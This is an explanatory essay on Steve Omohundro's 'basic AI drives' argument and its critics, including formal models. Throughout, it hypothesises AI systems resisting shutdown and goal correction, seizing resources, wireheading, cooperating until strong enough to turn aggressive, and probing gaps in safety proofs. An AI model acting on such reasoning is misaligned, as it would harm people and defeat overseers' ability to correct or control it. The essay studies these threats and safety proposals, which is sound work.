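# Steve Omohundro's case that advanced AI will seek to improve itself

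## The three papers and their central claim

In three papers, from 2007, 2008 and 2012, the American physicist and computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently capable machine with a goal will tend to improve itself, because doing so helps it achieve that goal. Omohundro holds a doctorate in physics from Berkeley, taught computer science at the University of Illinois and helped write the mathematics program Mathematica. When the first paper appeared, he was running Self-Aware Systems, a company in Palo Alto that was trying to build software that could redesign itself.

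Omohundro wanted self-improving software for practical reasons. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2007, he listed disasters caused by programming errors, including the Ariane 5 rocket that blew up 40 seconds into its flight in 1996, and said the average programmer produced about nine lines of working code a day (Omohundro, 2007). He concluded that people should not write software at all and that self-improving systems should do it instead. Such a system would have formal models of its own code, its programming language, its logic and its hardware. It could monitor itself as it ran, reason about possible changes and alter any part of itself. He said no such system existed yet, though he knew of at least five groups working toward one. The three papers concern how such a machine would behave once somebody built it, and whether other kinds of machine would come to behave the same way.

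### The chess robot

Omohundro's recurring example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good opponents. The goal doesn't mention money, computers or people, but Omohundro wrote in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that it leads to trouble. The robot would win more games with faster search algorithms, so it has a reason to rewrite its own. It couldn't win any games after someone unplugged it, so it has a reason to prevent that. Extra computing power would help, as would money for chess books and tutors, and nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. If an engineer tried to make the robot play checkers too, it would resist because it would have less time for chess.

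The reasoning extends beyond banks to space, where most resources are. In his *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro said, "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship."

The argument applies to almost any goal that takes computation or physical work, not only chess. Omohundro (2016) later reduced the argument for self-improvement to one conditional sentence: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can play better by improving your algorithms, then you should try to improve your algorithms. Here "should" means that the goal gives you a reason to try. In the papers, he mostly makes the stronger claim that the machine "will" try. To get from "should" to "will", he needed a machine that reliably acts on its reasons, and he borrowed his model of such a machine from economics.

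### Goals, utilities and rational agents

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, such as winning chess games. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because doing so helps achieve a final goal. Money is an instrumental goal for the chess robot, which would stop pursuing it if money no longer helped it win games.

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is to the system. For the robot the number could simply be how many games it wins. But a system rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it also needs probabilities. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

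EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the system takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. Suppose the robot can enter one of two tournaments. In the first it is sure to win 6 games. In the second it would win 10, but there is a 30 percent chance that the organizers cancel the tournament. The first has an expected utility of 1 × 6 = 6 and the second has an expected utility of (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) = 7, so the robot enters the second.

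A rational agent, in the economists' sense, is a system that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. "Rational" here does not imply good sense or decency. Omohundro stressed that the agent's preferences, held in its utility function, are separate from its beliefs, held in its probabilities. Experience changes the probabilities but not the utilities. A robot that learns more about the world therefore gets better at predicting how a bank robbery would turn out, but it does not become more reluctant to commit one.

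### What a drive is

Omohundro calls the robot's tendencies "drives". The abstract of *The basic AI drives* (2008) defines them as tendencies that will be present in a sufficiently advanced system unless something explicitly counteracts them. A drive is thus an instrumental tendency that arises under almost any final goal, but a system can go against it. In the Summit talk, Omohundro added that going against a drive has an economic cost, since a robot built never to copy itself may well win fewer games than one that can.

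The word "drive" is misleading because it suggests a feeling, and Omohundro encouraged this reading by writing of systems that "feel" pressures and even revulsion. His argument doesn't require systems to feel anything. If a program compares expected utilities and calculates that staying switched on scores higher, it has a drive to stay on, whether or not it has any experiences. Omohundro applied the same reasoning to companies, committees and bacteria.

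Omohundro's claim allows for exceptions. Designers can write a goal that outweighs a drive, and some goals, such as turning oneself off, never produce the usual drives. In the 2012 paper Omohundro called such systems "perverse" and set them aside as irrelevant to practical technology. A claim about what happens "unless counteracted" still risks being empty, since a defender can always say that something in a well-behaved machine must be counteracting the drive. The claim has content because, if Omohundro is right, removing a drive should usually make a system worse at its original goal, and people can look for that effect.

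### Three routes to the same drives

The papers reach their conclusions in different orders, and the order affects how much each one proves.

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro took self-improving systems as given and argued that their behavior can be predicted, even though a person who understands today's version of a system may not understand the version it writes tomorrow. Whatever a system's initial design, he argued, self-improvement removes the inconsistencies that waste its resources and so pushes it toward the rational agent of economics textbooks. He pictured such an agent as a device for converting resources into expected utility, and the four drives in the 2007 paper are ways to increase that utility. The agent can use its resources with less waste (efficiency), avoid losing them (self-preservation), gain more of them (acquisition), or find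 new ways of turning them into utility (creativity). He was fondest of creativity because he thought it might produce things like music and poetry.

An easy reply to this version is that people could choose not to build self-improving systems. Omohundro already answered this in his Stanford lecture that autumn. He imagined listeners dismissing self-improvement as the odd interest of a few start-ups, and told them that any AI would try to improve itself once it was powerful enough, because doing so would make all its later actions more effective.

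Omohundro wrote the 2008 paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with a broad, human-like range of abilities. He now derives self-improvement first, before goal clarification, rationality, protection of the goal, self-protection and the pursuit of resources. In his conference talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2009), he assumes only that the system has some goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it. He held that the argument applies whether its builders used neural networks or theorem provers.

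This ordering also helps with the apparent circularity in what Omohundro said in 2007, that self-improving systems become rational and that rational systems improve themselves. If a system that merely seeks a goal already has reason to improve itself, the argument can start with a fairly irrational machine and reach rationality later. The 2008 version therefore applies to the widest range of systems of the three. It also depends the most on its first step, that a machine well short of rational would see the value of changing itself and act on it.

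In 2012 Omohundro turned the order around again. He began with the rational agent, derived the drives from its need for resources, and got self-improvement out of the drive to efficiency, on the grounds that using resources better often means changing the structure of the system that uses them. (A year later, in *Rational agents have universal drives*, he gave self-improvement a heading of its own.)

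The 2012 paper adds an analysis of limited computing power. Full rationality takes an impractical amount of computation. A system that has to consider every sequence of A possible actions and S possible sensations over N moments needs on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ computational steps. With only ten actions, ten sensations and twenty moments, that is about 10⁴¹ steps. Real systems must therefore approximate, and Omohundro asked which design a fully rational builder would choose for a machine with a given amount of computing power. With almost none, the best machine repeats one fixed action forever, which is good enough in a world where the reward always lies to the left. With a little more, it responds directly to what it senses. As computing power increases further, the best design uses simple learning, then reasoning with a model of the world, then reasoning about its own reasoning. Self-improving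 systems, which model every aspect of their own behavior and can redesign themselves completely, rank just below full rationality.

This ladder narrows the claim about self-improvement more than Omohundro pointed out. He used it to explain that insects persist alongside mammals because a small brain is the better use of resources in a simple enough niche. By the same reasoning, a machine for a simple job may do best without the ability to redesign itself. He held that the drives apply almost as strongly to limited systems, giving the example of insects that expertly avoid predators without deliberating. That is a fair example of self-protection, but it doesn't show much about self-improvement, which needs a system that can represent its own design.

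### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might improve machines was more than forty years old when Omohundro took it up. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and human intelligence to fall far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Omohundro quoted the passage in his 2007 talks but left out this condition, although it is the part closest to his own subject.

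Good's argument concerns what such machines could do. In an earlier version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he imagined people putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. Omohundro asked what goals the machines would pursue, and argued that they would work on improving themselves without being told to. Good also saw that aims would matter. He wrote in 1959 that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Omohundro added an account of what to expect from machines with some other aim, even one as mild as playing chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed that account into a general thesis, instrumental convergence.

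### What Omohundro recommended

None of this led Omohundro to oppose building autonomous machines. In 2007 he advised choosing their utility functions deliberately and early. A machine that can rewrite everything else about itself will normally keep its utility function, so choosing that function is the only lasting way its builders can influence it. Omohundro warned that if they failed to choose one, the system would settle on one itself. He also wanted laws, and argued that even an agent without a conscience will behave in a society that reliably punishes it by more than it hopes to gain. He compared the task to writing the US Constitution, and expected that other AI systems would have to enforce the laws because people would be too weak.

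By 2012 he had expanded on why choosing the utility function is hard. Suppose the chess robot starts robbing people at cash machines, so its designers give it a strong aversion to coming within ten feet of one. It then robs people from just outside that distance. If the designers forbid taking things by force, it hires someone else to do it. Each patch blocks one way of getting money but doesn't change the robot's reason for wanting it.

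Omohundro's answer was the "Safe-AI Scaffolding" strategy. Engineers would begin with deliberately limited systems that could run only on specified hardware, for a set period, and on a fixed budget of energy and other resources. They would prove mathematically that the chance of a system breaking these limits is below some bound, since a cosmic ray can always flip a bit in memory. The system could search freely for solutions to its task, but it would also have built-in actions already proved safe, such as turning itself off when anything looks unexpected. People would then use these systems to help design more powerful and less limited ones and prove those safe in turn. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) compared the procedure to building a stone arch, which is stable once complete but needs a wooden form to hold the stones until then. The early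 systems would also model human values and forms of government for later systems to respect.

Omohundro conceded that a proof is only as good as the formal model behind it, and that a system whose goals conflict with its limits has reason to look for places where the real hardware departs from the model. The later systems in the scaffold pose a harder problem. They are supposed to serve the greater human good, and nobody knows how to state that in logic, though an engineer can state that a program runs only on a particular computer and only until Friday. The plan relies on the early systems to solve much of this problem, so they must be useful for moral and political questions while still being limited enough to contain.

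Omohundro has stayed with this approach. In 2023 he and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote a paper on provably safe systems. He discussed it on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), along with tamper-proof hardware and whether AI systems could produce the proofs themselves.

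## Why better algorithms and more resources serve almost any goal

Omohundro's argument that a system with a goal will improve itself has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Changing its own software or hardware is one of the actions open to the system.
2. A lasting improvement makes the system's later actions more effective, so it pays off over the system's whole future.
3. So for most goals, some change to itself has a higher expected utility than no change, and the system will make that change.

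The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro singled out changes to a system's algorithms and learning speed because they improve its performance forever. He later added that the system has to find and install an improvement only once, and that it gains more the sooner it does so.

The conclusion covers "most" goals, not all. In 2012 Omohundro noted that a chess robot's goal might count only the games the original program plays on the original hardware. That robot would have no reason to replace its program, because the new program's wins wouldn't count.

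### When studying pays

Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Omohundro's, that the chess robot has time for 1,000 games and wins 60 percent of them, so it expects 600 wins. If studying for the length of 50 games would raise its win rate to 70 percent, it would expect 665 wins from the remaining 950 games, so it should study. With time for only 100 games, it would expect 60 wins without studying and 35 with it, so it should just play.

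In general, if studying costs c games and raises the win rate from p to q, a robot with time for N games should study when

q × (N − c) > p × N, or equivalently N > c × q / (q − p).

With the numbers above, studying increases expected wins only if the robot has time for more than 350 games. If studying raised the win rate by only one percentage point, the robot would need time for more than 3,050. A robot that has time for 1,000 games but plays 500 before studying expects 615 wins, 50 fewer than if it had studied at the start.

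The argument therefore holds only if the system has a long enough time horizon and the improvement takes few enough resources. The system must also be able to recognize an improvement, which the example has so far assumed the robot can do.

Suppose studying produces a new search routine that is equally likely to raise the win rate to 70 percent or, because the robot misunderstood its own code, to lower it to 40 percent. If the robot installs the routine without checking, it can expect about 522 wins, fewer than if it had not studied. If it gives up ten more games to examine its code, it can find out which kind of routine it has and install only a good one, which raises the expected total to 611 wins. This is why Omohundro expected virtually every such system to have a strong drive to model itself in detail before changing anything. A bad change would last, and it could even alter the system's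 goal. But if the examination took 30 games instead of ten, the robot could expect only 598 wins and would do better to leave itself unchanged.

The strictest way to recognize an improvement is to prove that it is one. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), Omohundro described an algorithm that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2002. It spends nearly all its time running the best method it has found and the rest searching for a proof that another method is better. On large enough instances of any well-defined problem, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest algorithm for that problem. Omohundro said the result wasn't directly practical. A chess robot would struggle to prove that a new way of judging positions wins more games against human opponents, so it would have to rely on trial games, which take time and can mislead.

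### Using resources better and getting more of them

Everything a system does, whether computing or moving things around, uses up or ties up physical resources. Omohundro counted four basic ones: matter, space, time and free energy (energy available to do work). A system can therefore achieve more of its goals by using its resources better (the efficiency drive) or by getting more of them (the acquisition drive). Each can substitute for the other, since a search routine that runs twice as fast helps the chess robot roughly as much as a second computer would.

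Writers differ on how much of this to call self-improvement. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) defines it as a system redesigning itself to exploit its resources better, which covers efficiency but not acquiring more resources. Max Tegmark, in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), uses a broader category, "capability enhancement", which includes better hardware, better software and a better model of the world. He counts both using current resources well and acquiring more as better hardware. A system can also improve its model of the world without rewriting any code. For example, a chess robot can get better at chess just by watching its opponents and learning which openings they play badly.

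Omohundro worked out the efficiency drive in most detail for computer programs. In the Stanford talk, he began with the trade-off between a program's size and its speed. A heavily compressed program takes little space but runs slowly because it has to unpack itself. At the other extreme, a program can store the answer to every question in an enormous table and look each one up. The first additions of space usually bring the largest gains in speed.

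Now suppose two programs must share a fixed amount of space S, and the system wants the shortest total running time. If the programs get s₁ and s₂ units of space and take times T₁ and T₂, the best split satisfies

T₁′(s₁) = T₂′(s₂), with s₁ + s₂ = S.

The primes stand for the rate at which each program's running time changes as it gets more space. At the best split, a little extra space would cut either program's running time by the same amount. If it would cut the first program's time more, the system should move some space from the second to the first.

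Omohundro generalized this into the resource balance principle, under which a system should divide each resource so that a little more of it would add the same expected utility in every subsystem. His standard example is the heart and lungs. A bigger heart pumps more blood and bigger lungs take in more air, but they compete for space. If a little more heart would help the body more than the same amount of lung, the heart should be larger and the lungs smaller. At the best proportions, shifting space from either organ to the other doesn't help. He also applied the principle to memory. A system should keep a full record of an encounter with a tiger, because the lesson might save it one day. It should compress less useful memories and delete those of situations that will never recur.

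The principle works best where returns diminish, as they do with hearts and lungs. It can mislead when a part is useless below a certain size, because adding a little of that part does nothing even if adding a lot would help greatly. It helps a system tune its existing parts, but it doesn't show whether a completely different design would do better. Omohundro's self-improving system can redesign itself from scratch, so balancing its parts is only the easier portion of its task.

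The drive to acquire resources affects everyone else much more than the drive to improve algorithms, because resources such as computers may already belong to someone. Omohundro expected systems to acquire resources quickly so that they could use them for longer and get them before others did. They might trade for resources, steal them or develop new sources such as fusion power. In the Summit talk, Omohundro called this drive the source of most of the scary scenarios.

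### Where improvement should stop

A system can use the same reasoning to decide when to improve itself and when to stop. Suppose the chess robot can study repeatedly. Each session takes the place of 50 games and adds half as much to the win rate as the session before, so the rate approaches 80 percent but never reaches it.

| Study sessions | Win rate | Expected wins with time for 1,000 games | Expected wins with time for 10,000 games |
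|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 600 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 70% | 665 | 6,965 |
| 2 | 75% | 675 | 7,425 |
| 3 | 77.5% | 659 | 7,634 |
| 4 | 78.75% | 630 | 7,718 |
| 5 | 79.4% | 595 | 7,739 |
| 6 | 79.7% | 558 | 7,730 |

With time for 1,000 games, the robot should stop studying after two sessions. A third would add about 21 wins over the remaining 850 games, but it would use up the time for 50 games, of which the robot could expect to win 37 or 38. With time for 10,000 games, it should study five times. In both cases, it should stop once the next session would lose it at least as many expected wins as it would add.

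Omohundro's 2012 range of designs, from machines that repeat one fixed action up to self-improving and fully rational systems, follows the same rule that each step up must bring enough benefit to justify the computing power it takes. Simple learning does so when, for example, a machine can try two levers with unknown rewards for a while before sticking with the better one. Reasoning about its own reasoning is worthwhile only when a machine has a lot of computing power and a long enough lifetime. The lifetime requirement is another form of the horizon condition from the chess example.

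Omohundro then considered how the best design's expected utility changes as its computing resources grow. It never falls, because a machine can leave spare capacity idle, and it stops rising once the machine has enough to be fully rational. In between, each addition of computing power usually brings a smaller gain than the one before. His explanation was that a machine's first bit of computing power captures the broad structure of its surroundings, while later additions capture only nuances. A builder should therefore stop adding computing power when the marginal gain in expected utility equals the marginal cost of the resources.

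A system that applies this rule to itself also has to decide how long to deliberate. Omohundro recognized that thinking about thinking could go on forever, and answered that at some point acting has higher expected utility than thinking more. That is true of an ideal agent, but a limited one can't calculate exactly where that point is, so it will sometimes stop thinking too early or too late.

The rule also doesn't show that improvement will stop early. "Usually concave" is Omohundro's unproven judgment about typical environments, and the curve describes one task with a maximum possible score. The table also assumes shrinking gains. If studying also made the robot better at studying, later sessions could gain more or use fewer resources, and the best stopping point could be very far off. That possibility is the basis of Good's intelligence explosion. Omohundro's theory gives a system a reason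 to start improving and a rule for stopping, but the stopping point depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which the theory doesn't specify.

### A formal model of taking resources

Omohundro argued for the acquisition drive mostly in words. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) proved a version of his claim in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can choose there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it always picks the best strategy available.

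A region the agent doesn't care about at all may still contain what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a course of action that eventually returns more resources than it uses, as solar panels return more energy than it took to build them. They proved that if the resources from this region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, every optimal strategy includes taking resources from the region. If the agent cares slightly about the region and could lose at most Δu there, it still takes the resources whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than Δu.

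"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates why resources serve almost any goal with a toy "Bit Universe", in which every region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. If it doesn't care about a region, and enough bits elsewhere are still 0, it destroys all but at most one of the region's bits for energy. If it does care about the region, it leaves at most one bit there at 0. Either way, the agent arranges the region to suit its own goal, regardless of the preferences of anyone who lived there.

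The proofs are simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares remarked that people who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems still help answer the common objection that a powerful AI would leave Earth alone because space holds so much more energy. In the model, however much is available elsewhere, the agent passes up Earth's resources only if taking them would hinder its goals more than having them would help, or if it values what is already there.

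The 2016 theorems support the acquisition drive but add little support for the efficiency drive or the argument about self-improvement. The agent in the model is outside its universe and already finds the best strategy, so a better search algorithm would not help it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that they could represent "intelligence enhancement" only crudely, for example by letting the agent act more often once it acquires certain resources. They suggested extending the model to agents with limited reasoning, which might have an incentive to become more rational. That model would be much closer to Omohundro's first premise.

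### When cooperation pays better

The agent in that model also knows exactly what each action will bring, so it never has to worry about losing a fight. Carl Shulman, whose comments had led Omohundro to expand the 2008 paper, considered AIs that might be able to overpower humanity but couldn't be confident of it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that such an AI is less likely to win a conflict and also has less reason to start one. If p is its chance of winning, it gains from aggression only when

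p × U(victory) + (1 − p) × U(defeat) > U(cooperation).

If an AI values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and peaceful cooperation at 60, it should cooperate unless its chance of winning is above 60 percent. If people can credibly promise it a deal worth 90, that threshold rises to 90 percent. Shulman therefore suggested building AIs whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy, and making commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force.

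Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an agent will trade as long as it gains more by trading than by taking. But a system that is improving itself may also be raising p, its chance of winning. A system that cooperates when p is 50 percent might do better still by cooperating for now, getting stronger and then reconsidering, so the condition for aggression can be met later even if it isn't met now. His suggestion about easily satisfied demands is therefore the more durable of the two, because an AI that already has nearly everything it wants gains little from winning, however strong it becomes.

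### Programs that only play chess

This argument assumes a robot that can do more than move chess pieces. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, objected to that assumption in a 2018 blog post, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*. The post points out that a chess program searches a space people have defined for it, the moves of the game, and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power lets the program search more thoroughly, but it will never find the option of robbing a bank, because that isn't a chess move. The project holds that this is true whether the program uses hand-written rules or neural networks. A critic quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) similarly argues that a malicious programmer would have to equip the robot with the instructions and apparatus for such behavior.

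The objection is correct about ordinary chess programs. Rewriting its own code isn't a chess move either, so Omohundro's first premise doesn't hold for such a program. But in his AGI-08 talk, Omohundro was describing systems, like his robot, that can act in the world and have at least some ability to model and reason about the effects. Such a system can plan to acquire computers without a programmer supplying the plan if it knows that computers exist and help with chess, has some way of getting them, and searches its options well enough to connect getting computers with playing better chess.

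Responsible Intelligent Systems concedes that a program whose options reach beyond chess could find Omohundro's strategies, but regards the point as begging the question. It remarks that anyone who teaches chess to an armed military drone shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. The concession grants most of what Omohundro's argument requires, because he was writing about machines built to act in the world, which need wide options to be useful. The rest of the objection is a practical suggestion to keep a system's options as narrow as its job allows. Omohundro doubted that such limits would hold for a sufficiently capable system, because he expected it to treat any limit between it and its goal as an obstacle to overcome.

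## What self-improvement would do to a system's goals

The chess robot's goal has so far stayed fixed while its algorithms and resources changed. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself will also make its preferences consistent, which turns it into a rational agent, and will then protect them from further change. These tendencies can conflict, because making inconsistent preferences consistent requires changing some of them.

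### Circular preferences and losing bets

Omohundro calls a flaw a vulnerability if it makes a system lose resources without gaining anything by its own standards. In the Summit talk, he imagined an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose each trip costs $10 and the agent always thinks the better city is worth the money. After three trips it is back in Palo Alto with $30 less, and it still prefers San Francisco. If it starts with $300, it will run out of money after ten loops.

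Beliefs can have a similar flaw. Suppose a system thinks a horse has a 60 percent chance of winning a race and also a 60 percent chance of losing it. It will pay $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if the horse wins, and another $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if the horse loses. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $12 and pays out $10 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Omohundro considered flaws like this much more important than circular preferences, because most real decisions, even the choice between two freeways, involve uncertainty.

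The expected utility theorem connects these flaws to rationality. As Omohundro stated it in his AGI-08 talk, an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, using some utility function and some set of probabilities that it updates correctly on new evidence. The theorem concerns the agent's choices and doesn't require a utility function to be written down inside the agent.

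John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded expected utility theory in the 1940s on axioms, conditions they thought any rational person would accept. Omohundro saw that a machine with a complicated history might not satisfy any such axioms. He reworked the argument to show that violating them wastes the machine's resources, which gives it a reason to repair itself.

### Removing flaws in advance

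Omohundro remembered a male bird that saw its reflection in his car's shiny bumper and attacked it as a rival. The bird flew into the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this flaw because the bird's ancestors never lived among bumpers. If they had, the males that ignored bumpers would have left more offspring.

In a market, competitors take money from an agent by exploiting the flaws they find in it, which pushes the agent to correct only those flaws. A self-improving system can inspect its own structure and remove a flaw before anyone exploits it. Omohundro expected such a system to repair every irrationality it could find, as long as the repair didn't take too many resources.

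### How strong the pressure toward rationality is

The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) examined a general version of this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* and rejected all three of its premises: that any departure from the axioms exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss, that advanced AI will avoid such losses, and that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

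No exploitation argument supports continuity, one of the axioms. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires it to give up a sure B for a gamble between A and C once the risk of C is small enough. An agent that refuses every such gamble might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be strange, but the penny does reduce the agent's risk, so the agent hasn't accepted a certain loss. This gap in the argument is fairly small. Bales notes that people modeling AI could assume continuity for simplicity or use a weaker theory that doesn't need it.

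His doubts about whether AI will avoid exploitation weaken the argument more. A circular preference does an agent little harm unless the agent happens to face the right sequence of choices, or somebody knows about the preference, wants to exploit it and controls the things the agent wants. Fraud, threats and superior information also work against agents with perfectly consistent preferences. A machine might therefore gain more from learning about finance than from making its preferences more consistent, and full consistency would take an impractical amount of computation.

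A company, for example, can have circular preferences even when each of its board members has consistent ones. Suppose that on a three-person board, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies still vote this way despite fierce competition, presumably because others rarely exploit the circularity or because voting has other benefits.

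Repairing a circular preference also has a drawback by the system's present values. To escape its loop, the driver must give up at least one of its three preferences. Suppose it builds a successor that prefers Berkeley to Palo Alto. The successor will no longer waste money going in circles, but it will pay to travel from Palo Alto to Berkeley, which the present system regards as paying to end up somewhere worse. Bales's point is a problem for Omohundro's combination of drives, because a system that protects its preferences has some reason to protect the inconsistent ones too.

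Bales's last objection is that the theorem doesn't rule out any behavior. If the driver wants to be in San Francisco on Monday, Berkeley on Tuesday and Palo Alto on Wednesday, its $30 buys exactly what it wants. Any behavior maximizes expected utility under some utility function, so the theorem yields predictions only when combined with a claim about what the system values. Omohundro makes such a claim when he says his chess robot values every game won, at any time and place, and that claim supports more predictions than the theorem does.

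AI systems would still face pressure to behave rationally, strongest in situations that they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. Bales doubts that this pressure leads to full rationality, and he isn't sure that AI systems would modify themselves to avoid exploitation at all. This weaker result is enough for Omohundro's 2008 case for self-improvement, which doesn't require full rationality, but too weak to establish his claim that almost every sufficiently powerful AI will converge on the same architecture.

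### Why a system would protect its goal

In the earlier example, studying for the length of 50 games raised the chess robot's expected wins from 600 to 665. That calculation assumed the robot still wanted to win at chess afterward. If there were a 5 percent risk that rewriting its code would destroy this goal, leaving a robot that wins no games, the expected total would be 0.95 × 665, or about 632 wins, so the robot should still go ahead. With a 10 percent risk, the total would be about 599, and the robot should refuse. The break-even risk is just under 10 percent.

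This risk matters more when a system changes itself repeatedly, because the risk accumulates while each change adds less benefit. The robot with time for 1,000 games did best with two study sessions, and the one with time for 10,000 did best with five. If every session carries a 5 percent risk of destroying the goal, the best numbers fall to one and two sessions respectively. Protecting its goal therefore also gives a system a reason to limit self-improvement.

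Some changes would be worse than losing the goal, because they would make the agent work against what it used to want. Omohundro described an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist agent, gives it the goal of burning them.

Omohundro expected systems to reduce this risk in two ways. First, a system planning to modify itself would work out exactly what its goal is and write it down, since programmers may have left the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm. Future versions will make changes too, and they can serve the present goal only if they know what it is. Second, the system would make copies of its utility function and lock them in safe places. Both precautions help only if the system can tell whether a new version will act on the stored goal, because a version could have a perfect copy of the words "win chess games" and still not act on them.

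### The exceptions, and wireheading

Omohundro allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function is a physical thing stored somewhere in the world.

- A utility function can refer to itself. If a system's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, its best action is to change that function. Omohundro thought nobody was likely to want such a system.
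- Storing the function may take up a significant amount of space. The system may then delete parts that it doesn't expect to use.
- A system in a conflict may gain from a commitment to retaliate. It can add a preference for punishing anyone who harms it, even at its own expense, and show the new preference to its opponent. If the opponent believes the threat, the system may never have to carry it out. Omohundro credited this exception to Shulman.

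In all three cases the change is better by the system's present utility function, so Omohundro's reasoning still applies even though the conclusion is different. The retaliation case is the most important in practice because it doesn't require a strange goal or a shortage of memory, and a system might often have to deal with powerful rivals.

Wireheading, a different danger, is named after experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centers of their brains pressed a button to stimulate them and refused food and sex. Similarly, a chess robot whose goal is to maximize an internal count of its wins can stop playing and simply increase the count. Omohundro's answer was to define the goal in terms of what should happen in the world, such as winning actual games, so that the robot gains nothing from a false count.

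That answer explains why a system with the right goal would have no reason to cheat, but engineers still have to give it that goal. They can easily write a program that reads a counter, but giving a program a goal about actual games is harder because everything it knows about them comes through its sensors and memory.

### Formal models of agents that change themselves

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues put Omohundro's argument about goal protection into mathematical form. At every step, an agent in their model chooses an action in the world and is free to choose any utility function or policy (the rule for picking actions) for the next step.

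They illustrate the problem with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its designer intends it to look for good moves. A bug in the interface also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future. For the agent that Everitt and colleagues call realistic, the value of an action a is

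Q(a) = E[u(h) + γ × V(h, π′)].

Here E is the expected value, h is the history of events up to and including the action's result, and u is the agent's present utility function. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The policy π′ is the one the agent has after the action, and V is the expected value of letting π′ make all later choices, still measured by u.

A "hedonistic" agent judges a change to itself by the utility function it will have afterward. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but assumes it will keep following its present policy, as if changing itself could not affect what it does later.

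| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Takes account of how the change affects its later actions? | Response to the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Not necessarily | Uses it |
| Ignorant | Its present one | No | Is indifferent, so it may use it by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | Avoids it if it would lead to worse play |

The command gives the hedonistic agent a perfect score whatever happens on the board. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving and preventing anyone from restoring its old goal. The ignorant agent has no wish to change, but it could damage its own code because it sees no difference between harmful and harmless changes.

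Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, it will change itself only in ways that keep its later actions optimal by its original utility function. Suppose an agent playing a game chose a successor that would play badly after one of its opponent's possible replies. Keeping its present policy would have had a higher expected value, so choosing that successor wasn't optimal. The agent could still make harmless changes, such as switching to code that makes the same choices faster.

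The theorem confirms Omohundro's argument for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their current goal. It doesn't cover wireheading, since an agent that doesn't change its utility function might still change the chess program to report false wins.

Goal protection also creates a problem for the designers, because it preserves a bad goal as well as a good one. If they got the original utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn its goal gradually, it has a reason to turn off the learning and keep its current goal.

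### What happens when the agent makes mistakes

The realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, so it doesn't need better chess algorithms. The theorem doesn't cover imperfect agents, which are the ones with much to gain from self-improvement. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extended the model to imperfect agents and found that the kind of imperfection makes a large difference.

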